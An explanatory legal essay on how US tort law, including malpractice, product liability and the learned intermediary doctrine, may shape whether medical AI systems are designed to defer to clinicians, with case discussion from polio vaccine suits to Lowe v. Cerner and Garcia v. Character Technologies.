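# How tort law shapes whether AI is built to defer: the learned intermediary doctrine, malpractice and product liability

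## How can liability law affect whether an AI system defers to a person?

Tort law lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. When an AI system contributes to the injury, the possible defendants usually include the company that developed or sold the system (the vendor), the institution that deployed it and the professional who used it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes the purposes of tort law as compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence connects liability to AI design, because a company that expects to pay for a certain kind of accident has a reason to change its product. One possible change is to leave the final decision to a person.

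Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the brain. The vendor offers two versions. The advisory version flags suspicious scans so that a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, reads them sooner, but the radiologist still reads every scan. The autonomous version issues its own reports on scans it classifies as normal, and no one reads those scans or approves the reports. The software misses a bleed, and the patient goes home untreated and suffers permanent brain damage.

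Products much like the advisory version are on the market. *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Hall, 2025) describes a program that evaluates a head CT for bleeding in about six seconds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such tools as medical devices, and its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) specifies that they do not remove any case from the radiologist's queue. The autonomous version is hypothetical, but *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) mentions a related system with European approval to report on normal chest X-rays by itself.

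### When a radiologist reads every scan

In the advisory version, the most obvious person for the patient to sue is the radiologist, who read the scan and also missed the bleed. The claim would be for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The patient would have to prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused them an injury.

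Duty is easy to show because doctors owe one to their patients, but breach is harder. The court measures the radiologist against the standard of care, which is what a competent radiologist would have done with the same scan, and both sides usually call expert witnesses on this. The software's failure to flag the scan does not by itself excuse the radiologist, whose job was to read it. To prove causation, the patient must show that the damage would not have happened but for the radiologist's mistake, and that the link is direct enough for the law to recognise. If the bleed was already untreatable when the patient was scanned, the claim fails even if the reading was careless.

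The hospital can be liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The patient must prove that the radiologist was negligent, but not that the hospital did anything wrong. Alternatively, the patient can claim that the hospital was itself negligent, for instance by choosing the software without checking it or failing to train the staff who use it.

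Against the vendor, the patient could also allege negligence. Saenz and colleagues give the example of a developer that fails to keep its test data separate from its training data, and so never learns how accurate its system really is. The other route is product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for defective products. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open legal textbook, reprints the most influential modern list of defects, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. There are three kinds:

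- A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A corrupted copy of the CT software on this hospital's server might qualify.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. The patient might argue that the vendor should have set the software to flag fainter signs of bleeding.
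- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. The vendor may have known that the software overlooks very small bleeds and kept quiet about it.

Product liability is fully strict, meaning that the seller pays even if it was careful, only for manufacturing defects. For design and warnings, the 1998 Restatement on products liability substituted a "reasonably safe" standard, which brings the test close to negligence again, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell explains. Most complaints about an AI system's errors concern its design or its warnings, so strict liability helps the patient less than its name suggests.

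The vendor also has defences that the radiologist lacks. It can argue that software is not a product. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, courts have hesitated to treat standalone software as one, particularly when it serves as an advisory tool, though plaintiffs increasingly contest this. The vendor can also argue that it warned the radiologist and had no duty to warn the patient, relying on the learned intermediary doctrine, a US rule for prescription drugs and devices. Finally, it can point out that a trained doctor looked at the same scan and reached the same wrong answer.

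The claim against the radiologist is weaker if the software failed to flag the scan, leaving it in the ordinary queue for three hours, and the radiologist spotted the bleed as soon as they read it. The radiologist has probably done nothing wrong, so the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the vendor. The FDA's 2020 order lists this delay among the risks of triage software, along with delays to other patients' scans when flagged scans move ahead of them. So even a purely advisory system can cause harm that a later human reading cannot prevent.

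### When nobody reads the scan

In the autonomous version, no radiologist looked at the scan, so the simplest malpractice claim, that a radiologist misread it, is unavailable. The hospital therefore can't be vicariously liable on that claim.

Other clinicians may still be liable. An emergency doctor who sent the patient home because the report was normal, despite obvious symptoms of a bleed, could face a malpractice claim. Saenz and colleagues note that clinicians who use or review the output of a fully autonomous system may incur liability. The hospital chose to let scans go unread, and the patient can argue that this choice was the hospital's own negligence.

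But the vendor is now much more directly linked to the injury, because its software produced the only reading of the scan and it cannot blame a radiologist for failing to correct the result. A design defect claim also becomes easier to frame, since the patient generally has to identify a reasonable alternative design and the vendor already sells an advisory version. The vendor could reply that having a radiologist read every scan costs too much or delays urgent cases, and a court would have to weigh that. In California, at least, the vendor could not defend itself simply by saying that the AI acted on its own. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a state law, AB 316, that denies this standalone defence to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

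*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review, assigns responsibility for autonomous tools to developers and for assistive tools to clinicians. This rule roughly identifies who is closest to the accident, but it oversimplifies the law, because a patient may have a claim against all three parties in either case.

### Dividing the loss

When several defendants share the blame, a court has to decide how much each one pays. Suppose the patient in the advisory case wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the radiologist, 20 percent to the vendor and 10 percent to the hospital. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* groups the states' rules into three broad methods. Under pure joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any defendant. Justia's *Joint and Several Liability in Personal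 Injury Lawsuits* explains that if one defendant cannot pay, the other defendants bear that loss instead of the patient. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually try to recover the excess from the others. Under pure several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the vendor owes $200,000. Other states combine the two methods, for example by making a defendant liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault exceeds a set percentage.

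These rules affect how much a vendor gains from having a radiologist to blame. Under several liability, the vendor saves $10,000 for every percentage point of fault that shifts to the radiologist. Under joint and several liability, that saving is less certain, because the vendor may have to cover the radiologist's share if the radiologist's insurance runs out. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is liable for the radiologist's 70 percent as well as its own 10.

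### The hypothesis

Before a jury divides the fault, the patient's lawyer has to choose whom to sue. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that under British law the clinician is the easier defendant to pursue. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than a product claim, which requires expensive expert work to find the defect inside an opaque system. Their term "liability sink" compares the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar point with the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", which describes a human operator who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

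One hypothesis is that where a human decision-maker absorbs much of the blame, vendors have a motive to keep that person in the decision by designing, labelling and marketing their systems as advice. Some lawyers have already recommended this approach. *Shifting Liability* (2020), a note to device makers from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggested that the safest course might be to make clear in warnings, instructions and marketing that a physician should review every AI decision. The firm warned in particular about software that picks out normal images as needing no physician review, as the autonomous CT version does.

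Liability law can affect whether an AI system defers only if vendors have a choice, and to a large extent they do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set a system's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable system can be required to consult its user before each action. But liability is only one possible reason for choosing an advisory design. The software may not be accurate enough to work alone, or doctors may refuse to buy anything else. Regulation may also play a part, since Lawton and colleagues observe that systems positioned as clinical support reach the market more cheaply and quickly than diagnostic ones. A market full of advisory products would therefore not be enough to show that tort law produced them. Vendors must also weigh lower legal costs against what hospitals would pay for software that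 saves a radiologist's time.

If the hypothesis holds, the public is worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* cites a principle from the economic analysis of accidents, that a party with no exposure to a loss will invest too little in preventing it. A vendor that can count on the radiologist to pay for missed bleeds has less reason to make its software miss fewer of them.

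### Three meanings of deferring

Liability law could affect whether an AI system is built to defer to a person in one sense of "defer" but not in another.

In the strictest sense of deferring, the system cannot act alone. The CT software can flag a scan but cannot issue a report, and nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the billing codes for medical AI, classifies software of this kind as assistive in its May 2026 revision, which means that a physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output and write the report.

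A system can also have the power to act but ask first. Here the CT software drafts a normal report and holds it until a radiologist approves. Unlike in the first arrangement, the software can already act, and someone could remove the approval step by changing a setting. A system that announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless somebody objects is different again. The American Medical Association's guide has a level for such systems, which requires a reasonable opportunity to stop the action beforehand. That design is autonomous, because if the radiologist is busy and does not respond, the action takes effect without anyone's approval.

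Finally, deference may lie in the label, where the vendor states that a person makes the decision. An FDA (2026) clearance document for a brain CT triage tool reproduces the wording for an earlier product that detects bleeding, under which clinicians are "ultimately responsible for reviewing full images". That label matches the design, since triage tools of this type leave every scan in the queue. However, a vendor could attach the same sentence to the autonomous version while hospitals let it clear scans that nobody opens.

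Perhaps more often, someone would open the scans without really checking them. A radiologist who has to sign off hundreds of computer-cleared scans in an hour is formally in charge but has no time to catch errors. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II's argument that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. If he is right, an approval step may protect patients little more than a label does.

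A label takes almost no effort to write, while a real restriction takes engineering work and the radiologist's time. A vendor can get the legal benefit without changing its software if courts give weight to the label alone, but has to build the restriction if courts look at how people actually use the product.

### Where the rules come from

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case. The same missed bleed can therefore lead to different results in neighbouring states. Legislatures also pass tort statutes, as California did with AB 316, and federal law sometimes displaces state claims (preemption).

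Judges have had few chances to apply these principles to modern AI. Neel Guha and Michelle Mello reviewed 803 court cases for Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, not all of it medical. In October 2024 the American Law Institute approved a project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to develop principles for AI from existing tort doctrines. For now, much of the legal argument rests on older cases about prescription drugs, medical devices and conventional software, and on how closely an AI system resembles those products.

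## What is the learned intermediary doctrine, and when does it not apply?

Manufacturers normally have to warn users about the dangers of their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or many medical devices meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who must then tell the patient what they need to know to choose a treatment. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer, as Justice Groban explained for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024).

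### Where the rule came from

Chief Justice Davis (2007), in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, traced the first use of the rule, before it had its current name, to a New York trial court in 1948. A thirteen-month-old child had died after receiving too large a dose of a prescription suppository, and the plaintiff alleged that the manufacturer had given inadequate information about it. The court dismissed the case because it saw no reason to think that a doctor would set aside their own knowledge in favour of the manufacturer's judgment, or would rely on the manufacturer's information without reading it. It conceded that the same allegations would have been sufficient if the public could buy the drug without a prescription.

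The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967, usually cited as 1966). Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would suffer. Some courts had accepted that argument for over-the-counter products, partly because most buyers don't know they have an allergy until they react, so a warning wouldn't help them. The Eighth Circuit rejected it for prescription drugs because a doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient. A doctor who knows what symptoms to look for has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially one that develops slowly. The court thus used the phrase as a reason to hold a manufacturer liable,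 and Cornish kept her $80,000 award.

Other courts used the doctor's position to relieve manufacturers of the duty to warn patients. Judge Wisdom (1974) gave the main reason in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, which is that prescription drugs are complex and vary in their effects, and the doctor can weigh a drug's benefits against its dangers for a particular patient. He described the doctor's choice as "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". For example, a patient with a weak heart would need a doctor to judge which of the side effects listed in a leaflet matter most for them.

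There are also practical reasons for the doctrine. Doctors meet their patients, while drug companies have traditionally had no reliable way to reach them. Some courts have also worried that direct warnings would interfere with the relationship between doctor and patient. A California court suggested in 1971 that a patient given all the technical information might refuse a drug and endanger their own life. That argument is hard to reconcile with the modern rule that patients decide on their own treatment, but Groban still relied on it in 2024 when he rejected a duty to warn patients directly. He also reasoned that doctors can help patients understand the warnings and make their own informed choice.

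### The Restatement's version

Section 6 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) covers only drugs and devices that legally require a healthcare provider's prescription. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often adopt their rules.

Section 6(d) deals with warnings. A prescription product is defective if the manufacturer does not give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks to the right people, who are:

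- under section 6(d)(1), prescribing and other healthcare providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following the instructions or warnings;
- under section 6(d)(2), the patient, when the manufacturer "knows or has reason to know" that healthcare providers will not be in that position.

Section 6(c) protects manufacturers against claims about design. For most products, an injured person can win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Under section 6(c), a prescription product has a defective design only if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its benefits, that reasonable healthcare providers who knew about both would not prescribe it to any class of patients.

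This test is hard for a patient to meet. Suppose a painkiller damages the liver of one patient in a hundred, and the manufacturer could have sold a safer version. The original's design is not defective if doctors would still reasonably prescribe it to people who are allergic to the safer one. A patient without the allergy who took the original and suffered liver damage would therefore lose a design claim. They might still have a claim against the doctor for choosing the wrong drug, or against the manufacturer for a poor warning. Section 6(c) thus relies on doctors to give each product only to the patients it suits.

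Section 6(c) grew out of a dispute over an earlier Restatement. Comment k of that Restatement exempted sellers of useful but unavoidably unsafe products, such as the rabies vaccine, from strict liability if they prepared the products properly and gave proper warnings. According to Henderson and Twerski's *Drug Design Liability* (2023), comment k helped block design claims against drug makers until plaintiffs' lawyers began to weaken that protection.

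Courts still disagree about design claims. According to *Prescription Drugs and Design Defect Liability*, by Lindenfeld and Tran, some trial judges decide case by case whether a drug deserves protection, others follow the 1998 Restatement, and a minority give all prescription drugs immunity from design claims. *Restatement Third*, a post on the defence lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law, welcomed a federal court's decision to apply section 6(c) in Colorado, because medical devices often have alternative designs that a plaintiff could point to.

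### Vaccination clinics

The exception in section 6(d)(2) reflects a problem that arose in polio vaccination. Glynn Davis caught polio after a pharmacist gave him Wyeth's oral vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The jury found for Wyeth, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), in an opinion by Judge Merrill. According to LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense*, the court held that Wyeth had to warn the people taking the vaccine or arrange for someone else to warn them. No doctor had weighed the risks for each person, so the reason for warning only doctors did not apply.

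*Reyes* extended this reasoning to routine vaccination. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave a baby, Anita Reyes, Wyeth's oral polio vaccine. No doctor was present. The nurse had read the leaflet about the dangers that came with the vials, but the clinic's nurses did not usually pass the warnings on to parents. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. A jury awarded her father $200,000.

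Wyeth argued that the vaccine was a prescription drug and that it had warned the Texas health department. Wisdom accepted the general rule but upheld the award. The vaccine was not too dangerous to sell, since it had helped to cut polio from 57,879 reported US cases in 1952 to 33 in 1970. But clinics gave it in "assembly line" fashion, often without the time or staff to consider each child's needs. Wyeth should have known this, because one of its expert witnesses testified that the industry knew most people received the vaccine at mass events or county clinics. Wyeth therefore had to warn Anita's parents or make sure the health department did. The court said the result might have been different if Wyeth had neither known nor had reason to know how clinics used its vaccine.

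The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Judge Thornberry noted in a later appeal over the same type of vaccine. In that case, the first jury sided with the manufacturer, but the trial judge ordered a new trial because of *Reyes*.

The doctrine can apply even when a nurse takes the doctor's place. A 1989 decision treated registered nurses who gave vaccines as learned intermediaries, according to a summary of later cases published with the Third Circuit's *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug, Inc.* (1973). The doctrine did not apply in *Reyes* because the nurse made no medical assessment of Anita.

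### Contraceptives and advertising

In two other situations, courts have required manufacturers to warn patients directly even though a doctor wrote the prescription. *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.*, a 1985 Massachusetts decision, concerned a woman who had a stroke after taking contraceptive pills. The state's highest court reasoned that a healthy woman who chooses the pill over other kinds of birth control usually takes an active part in the decision, while her doctor's role is fairly passive, and that she might see the doctor only once a year. The manufacturer therefore had to warn her directly. As Davis notes, the court indicated that it would still apply the learned intermediary doctrine to prescription drugs in general. Other states need not recognise even this exception, and in 1991 the Arkansas Supreme Court applied the doctrine to oral contraceptives.

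A second exception applies when the manufacturer has advertised directly to patients. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted it in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about the contraceptive implant Norplant. The court thought the law rested on "images of health care that no longer exist", such as the family doctor who made house calls and whose advice patients rarely questioned. Direct advertising also weakens the claim that manufacturers cannot reach patients, since a company that advertises a drug's benefits on television can describe its risks there too.

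Few courts followed New Jersey. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*, which criticizes these decisions, calls *Perez* especially surprising because New Jersey's legislature had written the doctrine into a statute. It found no other jurisdiction that adopted the reasoning before West Virginia did in 2007.

### West Virginia's rejection of the rule

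West Virginia went further and rejected the doctrine entirely. In May 1999, Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed her Propulsid and gave her free samples from the manufacturer, Janssen. She died suddenly on the third day after she began taking the drug. Janssen tried to stop her estate from arguing at trial that it should have warned her personally, but the state's highest court ruled against the company, three to two.

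Davis called the usual justifications for the doctrine "largely outdated and unpersuasive". She cited figures showing that spending on advertising drugs to consumers rose from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, and described doctors' complaints that patients pressed them for drugs they had seen advertised. She also questioned how widely courts had accepted the doctrine, finding that the highest courts of only 21 states had expressly adopted it for prescription drugs. One more state, North Carolina, had done so by statute. A federal court had counted 48 states by including decisions by lower courts and by federal courts applying state law.

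The advertising argument did not fit the case very well, since no advertising was at issue, according to the Federalist Society article. Some of the doctrine's defenders also did not rely on an old-fashioned view of medicine. Girod (2007), in *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, called it an efficient protection for patients, past and present. If patients still depend on doctors to interpret technical information, seeing an advertisement doesn't remove that need.

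West Virginia's rejection of the doctrine lasted less than a decade. The West Virginia Legislature's *Enr. SB 15* (2016) adopted it as a defence for makers of prescription drugs and devices. Under the resulting provision, *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, a patient who sues over inadequate warnings must prove that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to warn healthcare providers who could have reduced the risk, and that this failure caused the harm. The Washington Legal Foundation's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) describes West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt the defence. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* encourages defence lawyers to argue for the doctrine even in states with no direct precedent.

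Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy* notes that the West Virginia statute follows the 1998 Restatement but leaves out the exceptions. Read literally, the statute could leave a family like the Reyeses without a warning claim, because no provider at the clinic was in a position to act on a warning. But the legislature also said it wanted to allow the doctrine to develop, which may give judges room to recognise an exception for such cases.

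### Bad warnings and other defects

The doctrine protects manufacturers only if they warn doctors adequately, and sending a notice may not be enough. Sterling revised its product card for Aralen in 1960 to mention possible eye damage, and its sales representatives gave the card to doctors. But the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. The company also blamed her doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature. The Eighth Circuit rejected this defence because Sterling was liable if it had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, whatever they had done.

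A patient must still prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. In *Reyes*, the court presumed that Anita's parents would have heeded a warning, and Wyeth failed to show otherwise. This is more complicated when the warning should have gone to a doctor, as in *Himes*. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. She alleged that the device's maker, Somatics, had not told her doctor that the device could cause permanent brain damage and memory loss. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known, and the trial court decided that this defeated her claim.

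The California Supreme Court disagreed with that test. Groban held that a patient can instead prove that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning, and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. The patient's own word is not enough, because an injured person may sincerely but wrongly believe they would have refused. Groban acknowledged that a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that their doctor thought necessary to save their life. He left it to the federal courts to apply the test.

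This ruling helps patients in California, but decisions in Mississippi, New Jersey and Ohio suggest that the patient must show the doctor would have changed the prescription. Under that approach, a manufacturer that gave a poor warning can escape liability if the doctor testifies that they would have prescribed the product anyway. The manufacturer may also escape liability if the doctor already knew about the risk. Groban did not decide what happens when a doctor would never have read the stronger warning. Boranian, a defence lawyer, reports that plaintiffs are already trying to extend the California ruling.

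Himes also argued that because Somatics had failed to warn her doctor, it should have warned her directly. The court rejected this argument because an inadequate warning to the doctor makes the manufacturer liable for any injury that results, but does not create a duty to warn the patient.

The doctrine does not apply to manufacturing defects. If a factory contaminates a batch of pills, the manufacturer is strictly liable under section 6(b)(1) of the Restatement, even if it warned doctors about the drug's ordinary side effects.

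### A separate warning to the hospital

A manufacturer that has warned the doctor may also have to warn the hospital. The Washington Supreme Court reached this conclusion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), a case about the da Vinci surgical robot. The manufacturer had advised surgeons not to use the robot for prostate removal on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or with earlier lower abdominal surgery. Fred Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such surgeries. His surgeon had performed 80 to 100 conventional prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first unsupervised robotic operation. The surgeon tore Taylor's rectal wall, and the complications left Taylor incontinent and unable to walk unaided. Taylor died about four years later.

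The jury found that the manufacturer had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that the manufacturer also had to warn the hospital. State law required manufacturers to provide warnings with their products, and the hospital had bought the robot. The hospital also decided which surgeons could use it, and needed to understand the dangers to set a sensible requirement. It approved surgeons after two supervised operations, while other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 to become confident. A doctor acts as an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient, but doesn't have a similar role for the hospital.

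Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, criticised the decision as an unwarranted expansion of liability. The ruling's reach is uncertain because the court relied heavily on the wording of Washington's product liability statute. Owens also left the manufacturer a possible defence by allowing the jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the manufacturer's conduct and the injury. Sterling could not blame Cornish's doctors in this way, but Bildsten had received the warnings and operated anyway.

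### Why individual judgment matters

In most of these cases, the manufacturer's protection depends on a professional exercising judgment about an individual patient. Prescription status alone is not enough. Wyeth's vaccine was licensed for sale only on prescription, but Wyeth lost because the clinics did not treat it as a prescription drug and the company had reason to know. *MacDonald* and *Perez* are less clear examples because a doctor was involved in both, but the courts thought the patient's own choice, or the manufacturer's influence over it, had taken over part of the doctor's role.

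However, courts do not usually examine how carefully the doctor thought. The Washington Supreme Court held, in a passage later quoted in Owens, that a manufacturer that gives proper warnings "may reasonably assume" that the doctor will use informed judgment. A doctor who prescribes in a hurry may commit malpractice, but the manufacturer is usually still protected unless it has reason to know that nobody is making an individual decision.

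## Does the doctrine protect the makers of medical AI?

A company that sells medical AI can rely on the learned intermediary doctrine only if a court treats its software like a prescription drug or device and the clinician like a prescribing doctor. Even then, the doctrine is a defence only against the claim that the company failed to warn. Vendors therefore often start with the broader defence that their software is not a product, so product liability law does not apply to it.

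### Is software a product?

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, attribute this to software being intangible and often looking more like a service. If software is a service, the patient has to show that the vendor was careless, whereas product status also lets the patient sue over a defect and sue any company in the supply chain. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most US decisions, along with the last two Restatements of tort law, suggest that computerised information is not a product. In one exception, a trial court found a printed chart for instrument landings defective after a pilot relied on it and the flight ended in a deadly crash, but Evans and Pasquale note that lawyers regard the case as an anomaly.

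A 2022 decision about hospital software made vendors' position less secure. Michael Taylor had surgery in April 2016, and his surgeon wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously afterwards. She entered the order in Cerner's electronic records software, choosing "daily" and "once" from its menus. According to the opinion in vLex's *Lowe v. Cerner Corp*, choosing "once" triggered an automatic start time of 10 a.m., which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy, so monitoring would not begin until the next day. But the order screen showed a start time of 4:34 that afternoon, and Cerner had fixed this display in code that the hospital could not change. Taylor suffered brain damage. His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, sought $50 million from Cerner, alleging two design defects and a failure to warn, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022).

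The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial, but the Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. MedCity News' *Federal court says Cerner may be on the hook in brain damage lawsuit* (2022) quotes the majority's conclusion that a jury could reasonably find both design defects. Boranian adds that the court found enough evidence to support the warning claim. The court let the case against Cerner continue even though the surgeon had chosen every setting herself, because the alleged defects misled her about what she had ordered.

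Few decisions like this exist. In their review for Stanford HAI, Mello and Guha found that the medical cases fell into three groups. Some patients, like Taylor, were hurt by faulty software for managing care. Others sued because a clinician had followed a program's bad advice, or because software inside a device, such as a surgical robot, had malfunctioned. Patients struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. They had to show how and why the software had made an error, which is especially hard with AI. Courts also did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about an order screen may influence a later case about a neural network.

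One case in the review directly supports the idea that vendors benefit from leaving the decision to a doctor. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), physicians used a heart screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The claim that the physicians should have questioned the result went forward to trial, but the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licensing agreement gave physicians final responsibility for decisions. The court's other reason was that the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law, so it is unclear whether the agreement alone would have been enough. Mello and Guha also found courts that had allowed negligence claims against software developers.

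Evans and Pasquale think FDA regulation should make courts more willing to treat medical software as a product. The FDA regulates products such as drugs and devices, while states regulate medical services. If the FDA regulates a program as a device, a state court that called it a service would in effect be deciding that the agency had exceeded its powers. Judges usually defer to the FDA on such technical questions. A court could still find that "product" means something different in tort law, and Evans and Pasquale accept that a state court might disagree with the FDA. Their argument gives vendors another reason to offer advice that clinicians can check, because federal law exempts some software of that kind from FDA regulation. A vendor whose program is exempt can more easily argue that it provides a service.

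Xu (2026) explains in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, while many US states still treat software ambiguously.

### The *Garcia* case and other chatbot suits

A much-discussed American ruling on whether AI is a product concerns a non-medical chatbot app. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that its defects caused his death. The defendants, who included Google, argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies,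 Inc.* (2025) at an early stage of the case, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Judge Anne Conway dismissed only one claim, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as an extension of the social media addiction cases, in which plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling.

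*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls Conway's distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. This objection is a serious problem for patients. If CT software misses a bleed, the complaint is about the software's output, and the vendor could say that the patient is really suing over bad information. Evans and Pasquale suggest that the patient could challenge the developer's choice of training data, arguing that the design was defective because the data included too few people like the patient. A jury would then decide whether using better data would have been reasonable, given its cost and availability.

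Conway also allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component maker, partly because it had allegedly built the model underlying the app. Goldman's blog warns that this reasoning could make any company liable if it supplies a language model for someone else's product. If other courts agreed, a patient harmed by a hospital chatbot could sue both the company that sold it and the company that trained the underlying model.

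The case settled in January 2026, before any appeal court had considered it, so Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. But similar suits have followed, as Etkin and Joralemon (2026) report in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit, was filed in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's developer in January 2026, alleging among other things that some of its chatbots had told children they were licensed mental-health professionals.

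### Is there a clinician between the AI and the patient?

If a court treats medical AI as a product, the vendor can invoke the learned intermediary doctrine as a defense. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the success of this defense depends on whether the AI advises a clinician or the patient.

Etkin and Joralemon mention a study in which ChatGPT wrongly found no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug. Taking both can cause dangerously low blood pressure. If a tool in a hospital's records system made the same mistake, the doctor could notice it before prescribing, and the vendor could argue that it had met its duty to warn by telling doctors that the tool missed some interactions. They say the doctrine "may still shield" the vendor in that case. If a patient asks a chatbot at home, no doctor reviews the answer, and the reason for protecting the vendor disappears.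 They find it unsettled whether such a patient's claim would fall under strict product liability, negligence or something else.

The second situation is common. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2026 poll in which about a third of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of these people presumably have a doctor too, but that should not protect the vendor. If a patient stops taking a drug on a chatbot's advice, the prescribing doctor did not see that advice, and the vendor never warned the doctor about its chatbot.

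Some arrangements are harder to classify. In a pilot scheme in Utah, a system called Doctronic can renew prescriptions for certain drugs. A doctor may have chosen the drug originally, but no doctor reassesses the patient's current risks when the renewal is automatic.

A clinician may also be involved but rarely intervene. Xu imagines a clinic whose chatbot assesses patients' risk of suicide. Clinicians review only the results above a threshold, and over a year they accept 99 percent of the "low-risk" results. The system is officially advisory, but Xu argues that it works almost like an autonomous one. The polio vaccine cases suggest that a court could take the same view if the vendor had reason to know that clinicians rarely intervened. An AI vendor may have much better evidence of this than Wyeth had, such as logs of how many seconds each clinician spent on a result before approving it.

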